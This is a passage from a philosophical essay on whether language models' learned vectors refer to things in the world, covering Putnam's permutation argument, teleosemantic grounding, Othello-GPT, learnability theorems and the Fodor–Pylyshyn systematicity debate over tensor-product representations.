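| friend | Amber–Christina, Bryan–Dana | Bryan–Christina, Amber–Dana | Bryan–Dana, Amber–Christina |
| enemy | Amber–Dana, Bryan–Christina | Bryan–Dana, Amber–Christina | Bryan–Christina, Amber–Dana |
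| Tall | Bryan, Dana | Amber, Dana | Amber, Christina |

If we swap only Amber and Bryan, "friend" denotes the function from people to their enemies, and "enemy" denotes the function from people to their friends. If we swap both pairs, "friend" and "enemy" denote the same functions as before, and only the reference of the names and "Tall" changes.

No sentence changes its truth value in either case:

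| Expression | Original | Amber and Bryan swapped | Christina and Dana swapped as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend(amber) | Christina | Christina | Dana |
| Tall(friend(amber)) | false | false | false |
| enemy(friend(amber)) | Bryan | Amber | Amber |
| Tall(enemy(friend(amber))) | true | true | true |
| "Everyone tall has a tall friend" | true | true | true |
| "Everyone tall has a tall enemy" | false | false | false |

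To see why this always works, let π be any rule that replaces each person with exactly one person and uses everyone once. Logicians call such a rule a permutation. The new interpretation gives each name the replacement for its old bearer. It gives each function symbol f a new function f′, and each predicate P a new set P′, such that

f′(π(b)) = π(f(b)), and π(b) is in P′ if and only if b is in P.

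Every term without variables is built up from names, so it now denotes the replacement for whatever it denoted before. A sentence that applies a predicate to a term keeps its truth value, because the replacement is in the predicate's new set exactly when the original person was in the old one. "Not" and "and" depend only on whether their parts are satisfied, so they preserve the match. "For all" also preserves it, because the replacements are the same four people as the originals. Williams proves the result for predicate logic in general.

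Four people can trade places in 24 ways, including the one in which nobody moves. Each way matches the names to the people differently, so at least 24 interpretations make the same sentences true. Four of them leave both functions unchanged. If each person trades places with their friend, the set assigned to "Tall" also stays the same, and only the names change what they refer to.

The argument still works if we consider the circumstances in which a sentence is true, and not only its truth value. This is a stricter test, because "Amber is tall" and "Bryan is tall" could have the same truth value and still be true in different circumstances. Let "amber" denote Bryan, and let "Tall" apply, in each possible situation, to the replacements for the people who are tall there. Then Tall(amber) is true in exactly the situations in which Amber is tall, as before. Williams extends the proof to these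 truth conditions, and notes that the argument's standing changes if truth conditions are more finely divided. For example, if the content of Tall(amber) includes the person it is about, the two interpretations give the sentence different contents, but we would still need to know what makes it about Amber.

The result challenges McDowell's reply. If only sentences constrain what words refer to, and sentences are equally compatible with "amber" denoting Amber or Bryan, then nothing seems to settle which of them it denotes. A defender could accept this and deny that it matters. But it would be odd to require that a network's vector refer to Amber while holding that there is no fact about whether the word "Amber" does.

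### A theory that cannot be false

Putnam used such reinterpretations in a more ambitious argument, usually called the model-theoretic argument. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) restates it as an argument about descriptions. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name gets a referent because the other words in the description already have referents. Lewis uses the term "global descriptivism" for the proposal that a whole vocabulary could get its referents like this all at once, with each word standing for whatever would make the speaker's total theory of the world true.

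But almost any theory can be made true in this way. Suppose a speaker is right about who is whose friend or enemy but wrongly believes that Amber and Christina are tall and that Bryan and Dana are not. If we let "amber" denote Bryan, "bryan" Amber, "christina" Dana and "dana" Christina, and keep the reference of the other words the same, all four beliefs about height become true and the beliefs about friends and enemies remain true. If words referred to whatever made the speaker's theory true, the speaker could not have been wrong about their heights.

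Lewis points out that some choice of referents will make any consistent theory true, provided the world contains enough things. A consistent theory is true in some structure, and we can substitute things in the world for the objects in that structure. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passes every empirical test, might be false. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that something besides the truth of our theories must constrain reference. The same problem arises for anyone who interprets a network by looking for the labels that make its outputs true. Millière and Buckner require that a representation be able to misrepresent, but if we can choose labels freely enough, the network will never misrepresent anything.

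### Constraints, and whether they are more theory

Many philosophers think that causes supply the missing constraint. On the account that Saul Kripke and others developed, "Cicero" denotes Cicero because a chain of uses leads from us back to people who had contact with him. Field welcomed such theories, although he doubted that a purely causal one would work. In the example, the interpretation on which "amber" denotes Bryan would fail if people's uses of the name went back to Amber.

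Lewis prefers a constraint on the referents themselves. Some classes, such as the class of everything silver, are natural because they reflect real similarities, while others are arbitrary collections. Words tend to refer to the more natural classes. Lewis regards the basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, as the most natural. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the basic ones. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between natural referents and true beliefs. This constraint would count against an interpretation on which "Tall" applies to Amber and Dana, who are not the tall people and may have nothing interesting in common.

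But naturalness does not always settle what names denote. When everyone trades places with their friend, "friend", "enemy" and "Tall" all keep their original referents, and one person is as natural a referent as another. Adding a predicate for a natural property that only Amber has would break the tie. The real world contains many more such differences than a table of four people, so the problem may be rare in practice. Lewis also expects some indeterminacy to remain. Quine had suggested that a word we translate as "rabbit" might refer to undetached parts of rabbits, and Lewis thinks these are only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all.

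Putnam replied to all such proposals that a constraint is just more theory. Suppose we add to our theory the sentence "a name denotes the person whom its uses go back to". The reinterpretation then applies to its words too. If we swap Amber and Bryan, "go back to" stands for a relation that holds between uses of "amber" and Bryan, "denotes" changes to match, and the sentence remains true. The same happens to sentences containing the word "natural".

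Lewis answers that the constraint requires an interpretation to actually assign each name to the person its uses go back to, not merely to make the sentence describing the constraint true. If the uses of "amber" go back to Amber, an interpretation that assigns the name to Bryan breaks the constraint, even though it makes that sentence true.

A sceptic can then ask how the words in Lewis's answer got their reference, and can repeat the question for any further answer Lewis gives. Following the philosopher Michael Devitt, Lewis replies that repeating the question is a way to win debates but is no evidence that the answer is false. A correct theory of reference might well explain the reference of the words that state it.

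Lewis sees a better reason why Putnam's reply is attractive. People can use words however they like, so it seems that a theory of reference must be true because we have decided to refer in that way. If so, the constraint would be one more thing we say, and it could be reinterpreted like the rest. Lewis concludes that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to, or even what it takes to settle it.

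This seems enough to answer the claim that no constraint could work. It does not show which constraint is correct, and Lewis infers that there is one mainly because he finds Putnam's conclusion unbelievable. But it does show that if causal links fix reference, a network must have those links, and training it to produce correct sentences about them would not be enough.

### Reference by stipulation

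None of this is a problem for a logician who sets up a formal language, because the logician can declare that "amber" denotes Amber. But Field points out that Tarski was writing about languages that mathematicians had used for years, so there was already a fact about what their words referred to. Philosophers such as Carnap proposed treating the clauses as rules that define a language only after Tarski's work. In a language defined this way, nobody could discover that "amber" had denoted Bryan all along, because a language in which it denotes Bryan is a different language.

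The declaration works because the logician already has a language. "Let 'amber' denote Amber" gives the new name a bearer only if the English word "Amber" has one. The detective who names Jack the Ripper also relies on words that already refer, and neither of them explains how those older words got their reference. The primitive terms of a formal language get their reference from the words of the people who set it up, and Field's question is still open for those words.

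An engineer can do the same for a network by declaring that one vector denotes Amber and another denotes Bryan. The vectors would then have primitive reference, as the names in a formal language do. But the declaration would hold however the network used the vectors, even if it never used the Amber vector or used it only when answering questions about Bryan.

In a formal language, the simple symbols refer to things only because someone has declared what they refer to. Requiring a network's representations to be "grounded like a formal language" is therefore a weaker demand than it seems, since it doesn't require the simple representations to refer to things without such a declaration. The difficult part of imitating a formal language is making the referents of complex representations follow by rule from those of the simple ones.

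## What could make a learned vector refer to something

When people ask whether a network's representations refer, they usually mean a relation that doesn't depend on an engineer declaring it and would hold even if nobody ever interpreted the network. Field wanted an explanation of such a relation for words. AI researchers call the same demand the grounding problem.

### From symbols to vectors

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem for AI programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. He asked how such symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word only leads to more Chinese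 words, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for.

Language models compute with vectors, which are less arbitrary than the symbols of older programs because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't explain how vectors could refer to anything, because similarity relates vectors only to other vectors, just as a definition relates words to words. Their vector grounding problem is to explain how vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on anyone's interpretation, given that the system manipulates them only according to their numerical values.

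A photocopied page means whatever its author meant, so there is no separate question of what makes the copy refer to something. But a language model writes sentences that nobody has written before, so there may be no author to appeal to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some models' vectors do refer, though they don't claim that these models understand language or have minds.

### Five kinds of grounding

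Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, and the table shows how each applies to a representation of dogs.

| Kind of grounding | What it links the representation to | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | – |
| Sensorimotor | A sensory representation, such as an image of a dog | What links the image to dogs |
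| Relational | Other representations, such as those for "pet" and "furry" | What links those to pets and furry things |
| Communicative | The concept that two speakers settle on in conversation | What gives each speaker's concept its meaning |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs | What makes the stored entries about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" concludes that only referential grounding matters for the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding link representations to other representations. It allows an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Relations among representations may be enough to give such words a meaning.

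Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor grounding, which he defended in *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023), a reply to the first version of the paper. In his view, "apple" is directly grounded for a speaker who can recognise and handle apples. Most words don't need direct grounding, and he cites work on dictionaries which found that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define all the rest. But those 1,000 cannot get their grounding from other words, and a system that only processes text has no other source. Harnad thinks a robot that could learn to recognise and handle the referents of its basic words might ground them.

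The objection in the table does not fully apply to this proposal, because handling an apple involves the apple and not just an image of one. The disagreement is about where the chain of definitions has to end. Both sides accept that reference can pass from person to person through words. Harnad requires each speaker to have some directly grounded words, and he says these words let blind people learn from what sighted people tell them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is enough for the chain to end in the experience of the people who wrote the text.

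### The argument from form

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known case against reference in language models in 2020. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate (summarised in Rhee, *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, 2026). They argue that a model that receives only form cannot work out what that form relates to outside language.

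Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering both people. It has never connected the word "coconut" to an actual coconut. Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail when asked about unfamiliar objects, for example how to build a coconut catapult.

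Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider a stronger version of the story in which the islanders never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing, so that intuition can't depend on the octopus making mistakes.

I would give the catapult prediction little weight either way. The stronger part of the argument is that a text's form does not settle what its words refer to, as the swapped interpretations of "amber" and "bryan" showed. But a text also has a history, which may connect it to coconuts even if nothing in its form reveals the connection. Lewis answered Putnam in a similar way.

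### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their own account of reference on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. They hold that a state must meet two conditions to refer.

The state must carry information about something in the world through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. This condition is easy to satisfy because every effect carries information about its cause. The state must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, certain visual neurons have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped earlier animals. If an optical illusion makes these neurons fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.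 This explains how a state can be wrong, which was the hardest of Millière and Buckner's three criteria to test.

Suppose a text-only model has a state that leads it to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". After the model's initial training, this state plausibly meets the causal condition, because people who had dealings with Canberra wrote about it, others repeated what they had read, and the model learned from their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this to how most of us know about enriched uranium without having seen it.

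The selection condition is harder to meet. Initial training rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. If a document wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training makes "Sydney" more probable in that context. A state that tracks what authors write would therefore help prediction more than one that tracks which city is the capital, at least where the two differ.

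Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless think that prediction can sometimes select for states that track the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so representing the situation can be more efficient than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

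In Othello, tracking the board is always useful because the rules determine which moves are legal. Ordinary text follows no such rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this part of their claim to certain domains.

They are more confident about models after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplest example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training then makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. If the judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the state that leads to "Canberra" survives because it helps the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on Australia. On this account, the state now has the function of carrying information about the country's capital. If it sometimes leads to "Sydney", it fails at that function and so misrepresents the capital.

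The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states refer, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and reference are separate matters, because simple animals have states that refer, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any such states.

The selection condition also implies that two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer. Suppose an untrained network starts, by chance, with exactly the same parameters as a trained one. The two networks would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained network's states refer, because the other has no training history. If they are right, nobody can establish what a vector refers to without knowing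 how the network was trained.

### Whose success the training rewards

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this selection history depends on people for its connection to the world. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose selection depended on activities such as feeding and fleeing. An animal that mistakes a predator for a rock may die. A language model's training instead rewards adequate language, as judged by the people who rate its answers. Cojocariu holds that grounding requires an organism's own encounter with its surroundings, so no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had merely mastered language.

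*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a narrower conclusion from the same weakness. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent towards human beliefs.

If all the judges believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, fine-tuning would favour the state that leads to "Sydney". A defender could reply that judges who prefer "Canberra" usually do so because it is the capital, so this fact helps explain why the state that leads to "Canberra" survived. But the judges' beliefs explain it more directly, and where belief and fact differ, training follows belief. I think this is a serious problem for the argument from human ratings, but it doesn't rule out reference, because states that represent what people believe about Australia would still represent something outside the text.

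The objection has less force when no one's opinion decides what counts as success. If a model is rewarded only when the program it writes runs correctly, a false belief shared by all the engineers won't make a faulty program run. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots and learn from images, language and actions. Some of these models' states survive training because they help the robot act successfully, which is closer to the cases for which philosophers developed teleosemantics.

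On their view, adding a camera or a body is not enough to make a model's vectors refer to something. A model that learns only to match pictures with captions succeeds if it finds the right caption, and it is doubtful whether this gives its states any other function.

### Words that already refer

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different argument, which needs no theory of what happens inside the model. As Rhee describes it, the words in a model's training text have histories of use that connect them to things, and what a word refers to depends more on its history in a community than on what any individual speaker knows or has experienced. This fits the causal theory of names that Field welcomed. On that theory, if a model's use of "Napoleon" continues the chain of uses that goes back to Napoleon, the model's word refers to him too.

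This account is externalist, meaning that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker. The philosopher Steffen Koch defends a related view for names and some other basic terms.

The main difficulty is saying when a system counts as continuing the chain. If ants crawling over sand happened to trace the name "Napoleon", their marks would not refer to him. A language model, unlike the ants, produces the name because other people have used it. But so does a photocopier, and we would normally say that the author of the page, not the photocopier, refers to Napoleon. It is therefore open to dispute whether a model is enough like a speaker to count as using the name.

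Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument covers a model's outputs more clearly than its internal states. A community of people uses the word "Napoleon", but no community uses the vector in the twentieth layer of a particular model. The vector might inherit its reference from the word. This is plausible for the vector that a model looks up for a token, which has a fixed link to a piece of text. It is less plausible for a direction in a later layer, which may respond to several words or to none in particular. The history of a word's use in the community doesn't explain why such a direction would inherit that word's reference rather than another's.

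### Reference as a profile

Rhee considers the externalist account correct but incomplete, and objects to the picture of reference as a hook that links one word to one thing. We can't inspect such hooks in other people, so we judge that someone is referring to Paris from how they use the name, whether they can tell the city from others, how they respond to correction, and whether they can keep to the topic. Rhee therefore treats reference as a profile, a structured collection of descriptions, inferences, memories and social uses through which an expression picks something out. The profile of "Paris" leads to the French capital in one context and to the town in Texas in another.

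A language model lacks human memories and perceptions, but Rhee argues that human practice leaves traces in language, which training turns into relations among numbers. No single vector has to contain the whole profile, because the model stores it across many parameters, often overlapping with other profiles, and uses the context to recover the relevant part. Rhee cites as indirect evidence experiments that found features in models for particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. He concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on human language.

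The account describes well how we decide what someone is referring to, but it is less clear that it explains what reference is. A doctor recognises measles from a pattern of symptoms, but the disease is the infection that causes them. If a model's profile of "Amber" consists only of relations to other words, the swapped interpretations fit it as well as the intended one. Rhee avoids this problem by keeping human practice as the source of reference, so the account still needs something like the causal chains it was meant to supplement.

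### What a learner can work out from assertions

These arguments leave open how much of a language's semantics a learner could in principle recover from text. In 2021 William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith proved two results about this question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

They started from the tests that programmers write into their code, such as a line asserting that "2+3" equals "5". A reader can learn from such a line that two expressions have the same value, but not what the value is. In their model, a learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a correct answer, which is the kind of information an assertion provides. This is much better evidence than real text provides, so anything the learner can't do here would be at least as hard to guarantee from ordinary text containing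 the same kind of information.

The learner must emulate the semantics by producing a representation for each expression. Given two of these representations and a context, a second program must be able to determine whether the expressions have the same value in that context, without making further queries.

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In the language of the four people, the terms without variables meet this requirement. For example, enemy(friend(amber)) denotes Bryan wherever it appears. Merrill and his co-authors proved that a single procedure can emulate every strongly transparent language. Given an expression, the procedure goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string as the representation. The search always ends, because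 the expression itself will match if nothing earlier does. For enemy(friend(amber)), the first match is the name "bryan", which becomes the representation of all terms for Bryan and no others.

The guarantee fails once a context can give a variable its value. A simplified version of the argument uses a family of programming languages with a hidden threshold, M. M is a different whole number in each language, except in one where there is no upper limit and every number counts as less than M. The learner has to represent the expression "n < M", where the context supplies the value of n.

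Suppose the language is the one with no limit. The learner queries whether "n < M" is true when n is 1, 50, and so on, and the answer is always yes. It must eventually stop and produce a representation. Suppose the largest number it has queried by then is 100. If M had been 101, the learner would have received the same answers and produced the same representation. The second program would then have to give the same answer for both languages when n is 101. But for that n, "n < M" is true in the language without a limit and false in the other. So no procedure can emulate every language in the family.

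The difficulty comes from the variable, not from M being hidden. The learner could represent "101 < M" by asking whether it is true, but with a variable, one representation has to be correct for every value that a context might supply. The same feature led Tarski to define truth through satisfaction. The value of an open formula is a class of assignments, and finitely many questions may not determine an infinite class. In the four-person structure, four questions would be enough for Tall(enemy(x)). The theorem therefore rules out a method that is certain to work for every language of this kind. It doesn't show that variables are unlearnable, or that a network couldn't learn a particular language that contains them.

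Zhaofeng Wu, Merrill and colleagues followed this up with experiments in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2023). They trained models from scratch on an artificial language of logical formulas. When every expression had the same value in all contexts, the models learned to tell which expressions were equivalent. When the researchers changed only the language's values, making them depend on context, the models did worse. The team also tested GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences with verbs like "believes", after which two names for the same person can't always replace each other. The models did not represent this difference well, but they are several generations behind current systems, so this result may be out of date.

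Later work suggests that text contains more evidence than assertions of equality. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2024 paper by Merrill and others as evidence that models can learn which sentences entail which from how often sentences occur together. The paper's theory assumed that people avoid redundancy, so they are unlikely to write a sentence that follows from one they have already written. The researchers could detect entailment from models' probabilities well above chance, but the test worked in the opposite direction to their prediction, apparently because people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumed.

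All of this evidence concerns relations between expressions. A learner that represents enemy(friend(amber)) as "bryan" has learned that the two terms refer to the same person, but not who that person is.

### Whether a recursive rule could use these referents

Even a correct account of reference would not provide the objects and functions that Tarski's clauses start from if it assigned reference only to whole sentences or to states that a network never combines.

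A system can get sameness of reference right for every expression without following a recursive rule, provided that someone keeps answering its queries. The procedure for strongly transparent languages does this. It finds a correct representation for every term without using the term's parts. It treats enemy(friend(amber)) as a single string and makes new queries about it, even if it has already found representations for amber and friend(amber). A network cannot make such queries about a new term, so it would need some other way to extend what it has learned.

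Mandelkern and Linzen's account supplies referents of the right kind. If a model's words refer as ours do, then "Amber's friend" in its output refers to Christina by the ordinary rules of English. But those rules belong to the community's language, and they apply to the sentence however the model produced it. The sentence would have the same compositional semantics even if the model had memorised it.

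The teleosemantic account is more promising for internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish basic representations from complex ones, which get some of their meaning from the basic ones. Othello-GPT comes close to having usable parts, because researchers can change how the model represents one square and it will make predictions that fit the new board. However, a board is a fixed set of squares, each with one of three values. Nothing in the example corresponds to applying "enemy of" to the result of "friend of", and then applying another function to that.

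The account is also incomplete for new combinations. A state that stands for Amber may have a history of selection, but the state a network forms when it first processes a long description has none of its own. If that state refers to Bryan, it must do so because of the histories of its parts and the way the network combines them, and the two conditions don't specify how that works. So teleosemantics could supply the referents that a recursive rule starts from, but it needs such a rule to explain how anything new refers.

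Rhee's profiles are harder to fit into Tarski's clauses, which take objects as inputs. If the profile of "Paris" picks out the French capital in a particular sentence, the clauses can use that city as the word's referent there, much as Field proposed for ambiguous names. But Rhee thinks reference often belongs to a stretch of discourse and not to any single word in it. When it does, the individual words have no referents for the clauses to use.

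An experiment reported this month separates the two requirements. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) tested an agent in a simple simulated grid, comparing its interpretations of symbols with a standard they had set themselves. The agent interpreted all six basic symbols accurately, with a largest error of 0.098, for "WEST" (zero is an exact match). But it failed on a withheld combination. When the researchers applied the intended rule to the agent's own interpretations of the parts, the result was correct, so the agent failed because it had not followed the rule.

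## The argument that networks have no constituents to interpret

The agent in the simulated grid interpreted its basic symbols accurately but still got a new combination wrong. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a general reason to expect such failures. They argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a network's representations don't have parts the way terms and sentences do, so a rule for combining parts has nothing to apply to. They were criticizing connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units.

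### From systematic thought to structured representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the claim that thought, like language, is systematic, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A mind that stored each thought as a separate item, as one of Evans's two speakers stored sentences, could have one of these abilities without the other. Since people who have one reliably have the other, something must explain why.

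Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. This requires the mind's complex representations to contain simpler ones, and to get their meaning from the meanings and arrangement of those parts. It also requires mental processes to respond to this structure. For example, a process might take any representation of the form "P and Q" and produce P, whatever P and Q are about. Fodor and Pylyshyn call systems that meet both requirements Classical. For them, a word only has to make approximately the same contribution everywhere, which leaves room for idioms and for words like "good", whose contribution depends on the noun that follows.

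They then argue that networks don't meet these demands. They agree with connectionists that a network's states can represent things, and that a unit's label specifies what the unit represents. But if a network has one unit labelled "amber" and another labelled "friend(amber)", the second label contains the first, while neither unit contains the other. A connection between the units only lets activity in one affect activity in the other. A designer could include these two units without including one labelled "friend(bryan)", so nothing about the network makes it systematic.

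Giving each word its own unit doesn't help. The units for "friend", "enemy", "amber" and "bryan" would all be active for both "Amber's friend and Bryan's enemy" and "Bryan's friend and Amber's enemy". Fodor and Pylyshyn also don't think it makes much difference if each representation is a pattern across many units.

They do accept that engineers could wire a network to run a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. Their theory of the mind is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, but if they explain it by having the network implement a symbol system, they have not offered an alternative to the symbolic theory.

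The dilemma is more serious for connectionism as a theory of the mind than for compositional reference in networks. A network that implements a symbol system has the constituents that a recursive semantics needs, even if it is not an alternative to Fodor's theory. So the argument counts only against networks that do not implement a symbol system, and it leaves open whether training produces networks that do.

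### What Tarski's clauses apply to

Clause D3 determines the referent of friend(amber) from the referent of amber, so it doesn't apply if a network has only a single unit for the whole term. The theorist would have to list the referents of such units one by one.

But the clauses require the expression to have parts, not its referent. The term friend(amber) contains the name amber, but its referent, Christina, does not contain Amber. A system could evaluate enemy(friend(amber)) from the inside out, tracking only the current referent. It would go from Amber to Christina to Bryan, following D3 at each step, and its final state would stand for Bryan without any trace of "friend" or "amber".

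In a recursive semantics, a vector could stand for either an expression or the expression's referent. If it stands for the expression, the expression's parts have to be available to whatever process interprets it. If it stands for the referent, those parts only have to be available while the network computes the vector.

### Smolensky's tensor products

The best-known reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn is Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which showed how to store a structured expression as a vector of activity in a network. The method separates the positions in a structure, called roles, from the items that occupy them, called fillers.

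The term friend(amber) has a function role, which friend fills, and an argument role, which amber fills. Let the filler vectors be friend = (3,1) and amber = (1,2), and let the role vectors be (1,0) for the function and (0,1) for the argument. To bind a filler to its role, we multiply every number in the role vector by every number in the filler vector. The result is called a tensor product, and here it is a matrix with two rows:

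- (1,0) with (3,1) gives the rows (3,1) and (0,0).
- (0,1) with (1,2) gives the rows (0,0) and (1,2).

Adding the two matrices gives the representation of friend(amber), with rows (3,1) and (1,2). To recover the argument, we multiply this matrix by the argument's role, (0,1). This takes zero times the top row plus one times the bottom row, which is (1,2), the vector for amber. If we had just added the two fillers, we would have got (4,3) in either order, and could not have told which was the function and which was the argument.

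The fillers are easy to see in this example only because we chose roles that give each one its own row. If the function's role is instead (1,1) and the argument's is (1,−1), the matrix has rows (4,3) and (2,−1). Neither row is friend or amber, and changing amber would change both. But multiplying the matrix by the argument's role gives (4,3) − (2,−1) = (2,4), and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role vector, gives (1,2), the vector for amber.

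Recovery works only for some choices of roles. Penn's *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* gives two sufficient conditions. If the roles are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying by a role recovers its filler. If they are only linearly independent (no role is a linear combination of the others), the fillers can still be recovered, but with different multipliers. If both positions had the same role vector, only the sum of the fillers could be recovered.

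Longer terms need larger representations. The matrix for friend(amber) has four numbers. Using it as the argument of enemy takes eight numbers for the argument alone, and each further function doubles this. Some later systems avoid this growth by compressing the result. *Concepts as plug & play devices* describes one that uses circular convolution, which can be applied repeatedly but allows only imperfect recovery of the parts. A network with a fixed number of units therefore has to limit the depth of the terms it handles or accept errors.

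The matrix for friend(amber) also isn't a representation of Christina. It records which words fill which positions. Tensor products therefore provide constituents that Tarski's clauses can apply to, but the network would need a further process to apply those clauses to friend and amber and produce a vector for Christina.

### Containing parts and allowing their recovery

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used cases like this to question whether systematicity requires representations that contain their parts. In 1990, he called a structure concatenative if it contains its parts, as "friend(amber)" contains "amber". He contrasted this with functional structure, in which general and reliable procedures build a whole from its parts and recover them, even if the whole does not contain them.

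Gödel's code numbers have functional structure. If friend has the code 1 and amber has the code 2, we can code friend(amber) as 2¹ × 3² = 18. The numeral "18" contains neither "friend" nor "amber", but we can factorise 18 to recover the symbols and their order. Swapping the symbols would give 2² × 3¹ = 12. Similarly, we can recover the fillers from the matrix with rows (4,3) and (2,−1), even though neither appears in it.

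Functional structure is enough for a recursive semantics. Montague's equation doesn't require an expression to be formed by placing its parts side by side. A truth definition needs a definite way to find the immediate parts of each expression, and a decoding procedure provides one just as well as brackets do.

### Whether recoverable parts do any work

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that recoverable parts cannot explain systematicity. On their definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. When a network is in the state with rows (4,3) and (2,−1), the vector (1,2) is not present. A mathematician can calculate it, but the network's next state depends on the four numbers in those rows. They concluded that a part like amber plays no causal role in what the network does, so it can't explain why the network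 handles related terms alike. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, attacked Smolensky again after Smolensky announced that vectors encoding Classical trees had solved the problem in principle.

The rejoinder should be taken seriously, partly because different parts can produce the same matrix. We obtained the rows (4,3) and (2,−1) by binding friend and amber to the roles (1,1) and (1,−1), but binding the fillers (4,3) and (2,−1) to the roles (1,0) and (0,1) gives the same matrix. If nothing in how the network uses the matrix favors one decomposition over the other, friend and amber are parts of the matrix only because the analyst prefers to divide it that way.

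But a later layer can recover the vector for amber by multiplying the matrix by the vector for the argument's role. The vector for amber is then an actual state of the network and can affect later processing. Even a layer that works on the whole matrix at once may respond to changes in amber in the same way across many terms. Interventions can test whether a trained network does either.

Fodor and McLaughlin also thought that a connectionist had to show why systematicity follows as a matter of law, since one can wire a network to be systematic or not. This requirement seems too strong, because one can also build a symbol system either way. A programmer could write a program that accepts friend(amber) and rejects friend(bryan), even though both expressions have constituents. A symbol system is systematic because its rules apply to all expressions of a given form, and a network could also learn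 such rules.

The dispute did not end in agreement. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defends Smolensky's claim to explain systematicity without implementing a Classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* says that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and others. Much of this disagreement is about whether a network with recoverable parts is a new kind of architecture or an unusual implementation of a Classical one, but a recursive semantics could apply to the network in either case.

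### Fuzzy cacti and fuzzy penguins

A different objection to tensor products is that they make a predicate's contribution depend too much on what it applies to. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, point out that a fuzzy cactus and a fuzzy penguin both belong to the set of fuzzy things, which ought to make them similar. They argue that taking the tensor product of "fuzzy" with "cactus" or "penguin" loses this similarity.

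We can see why using the numbers we used for friend and amber. Let fuzzy = (3,1), cactus = (1,2) and penguin = (2,−1). We can measure the similarity of two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For cactus and penguin this gives 2 − 2 = 0, so they are unrelated. The tensor product of fuzzy and cactus has the rows (3,6) and (1,2), and that of fuzzy and penguin has the rows (6,−3) and (2,−1). Their similarity is 18 − 18 + 2 − 2 = 0. In general, the similarity of two such products is the similarity of the predicates times the similarity of the arguments, so two products that share a predicate still have zero similarity if their arguments do.

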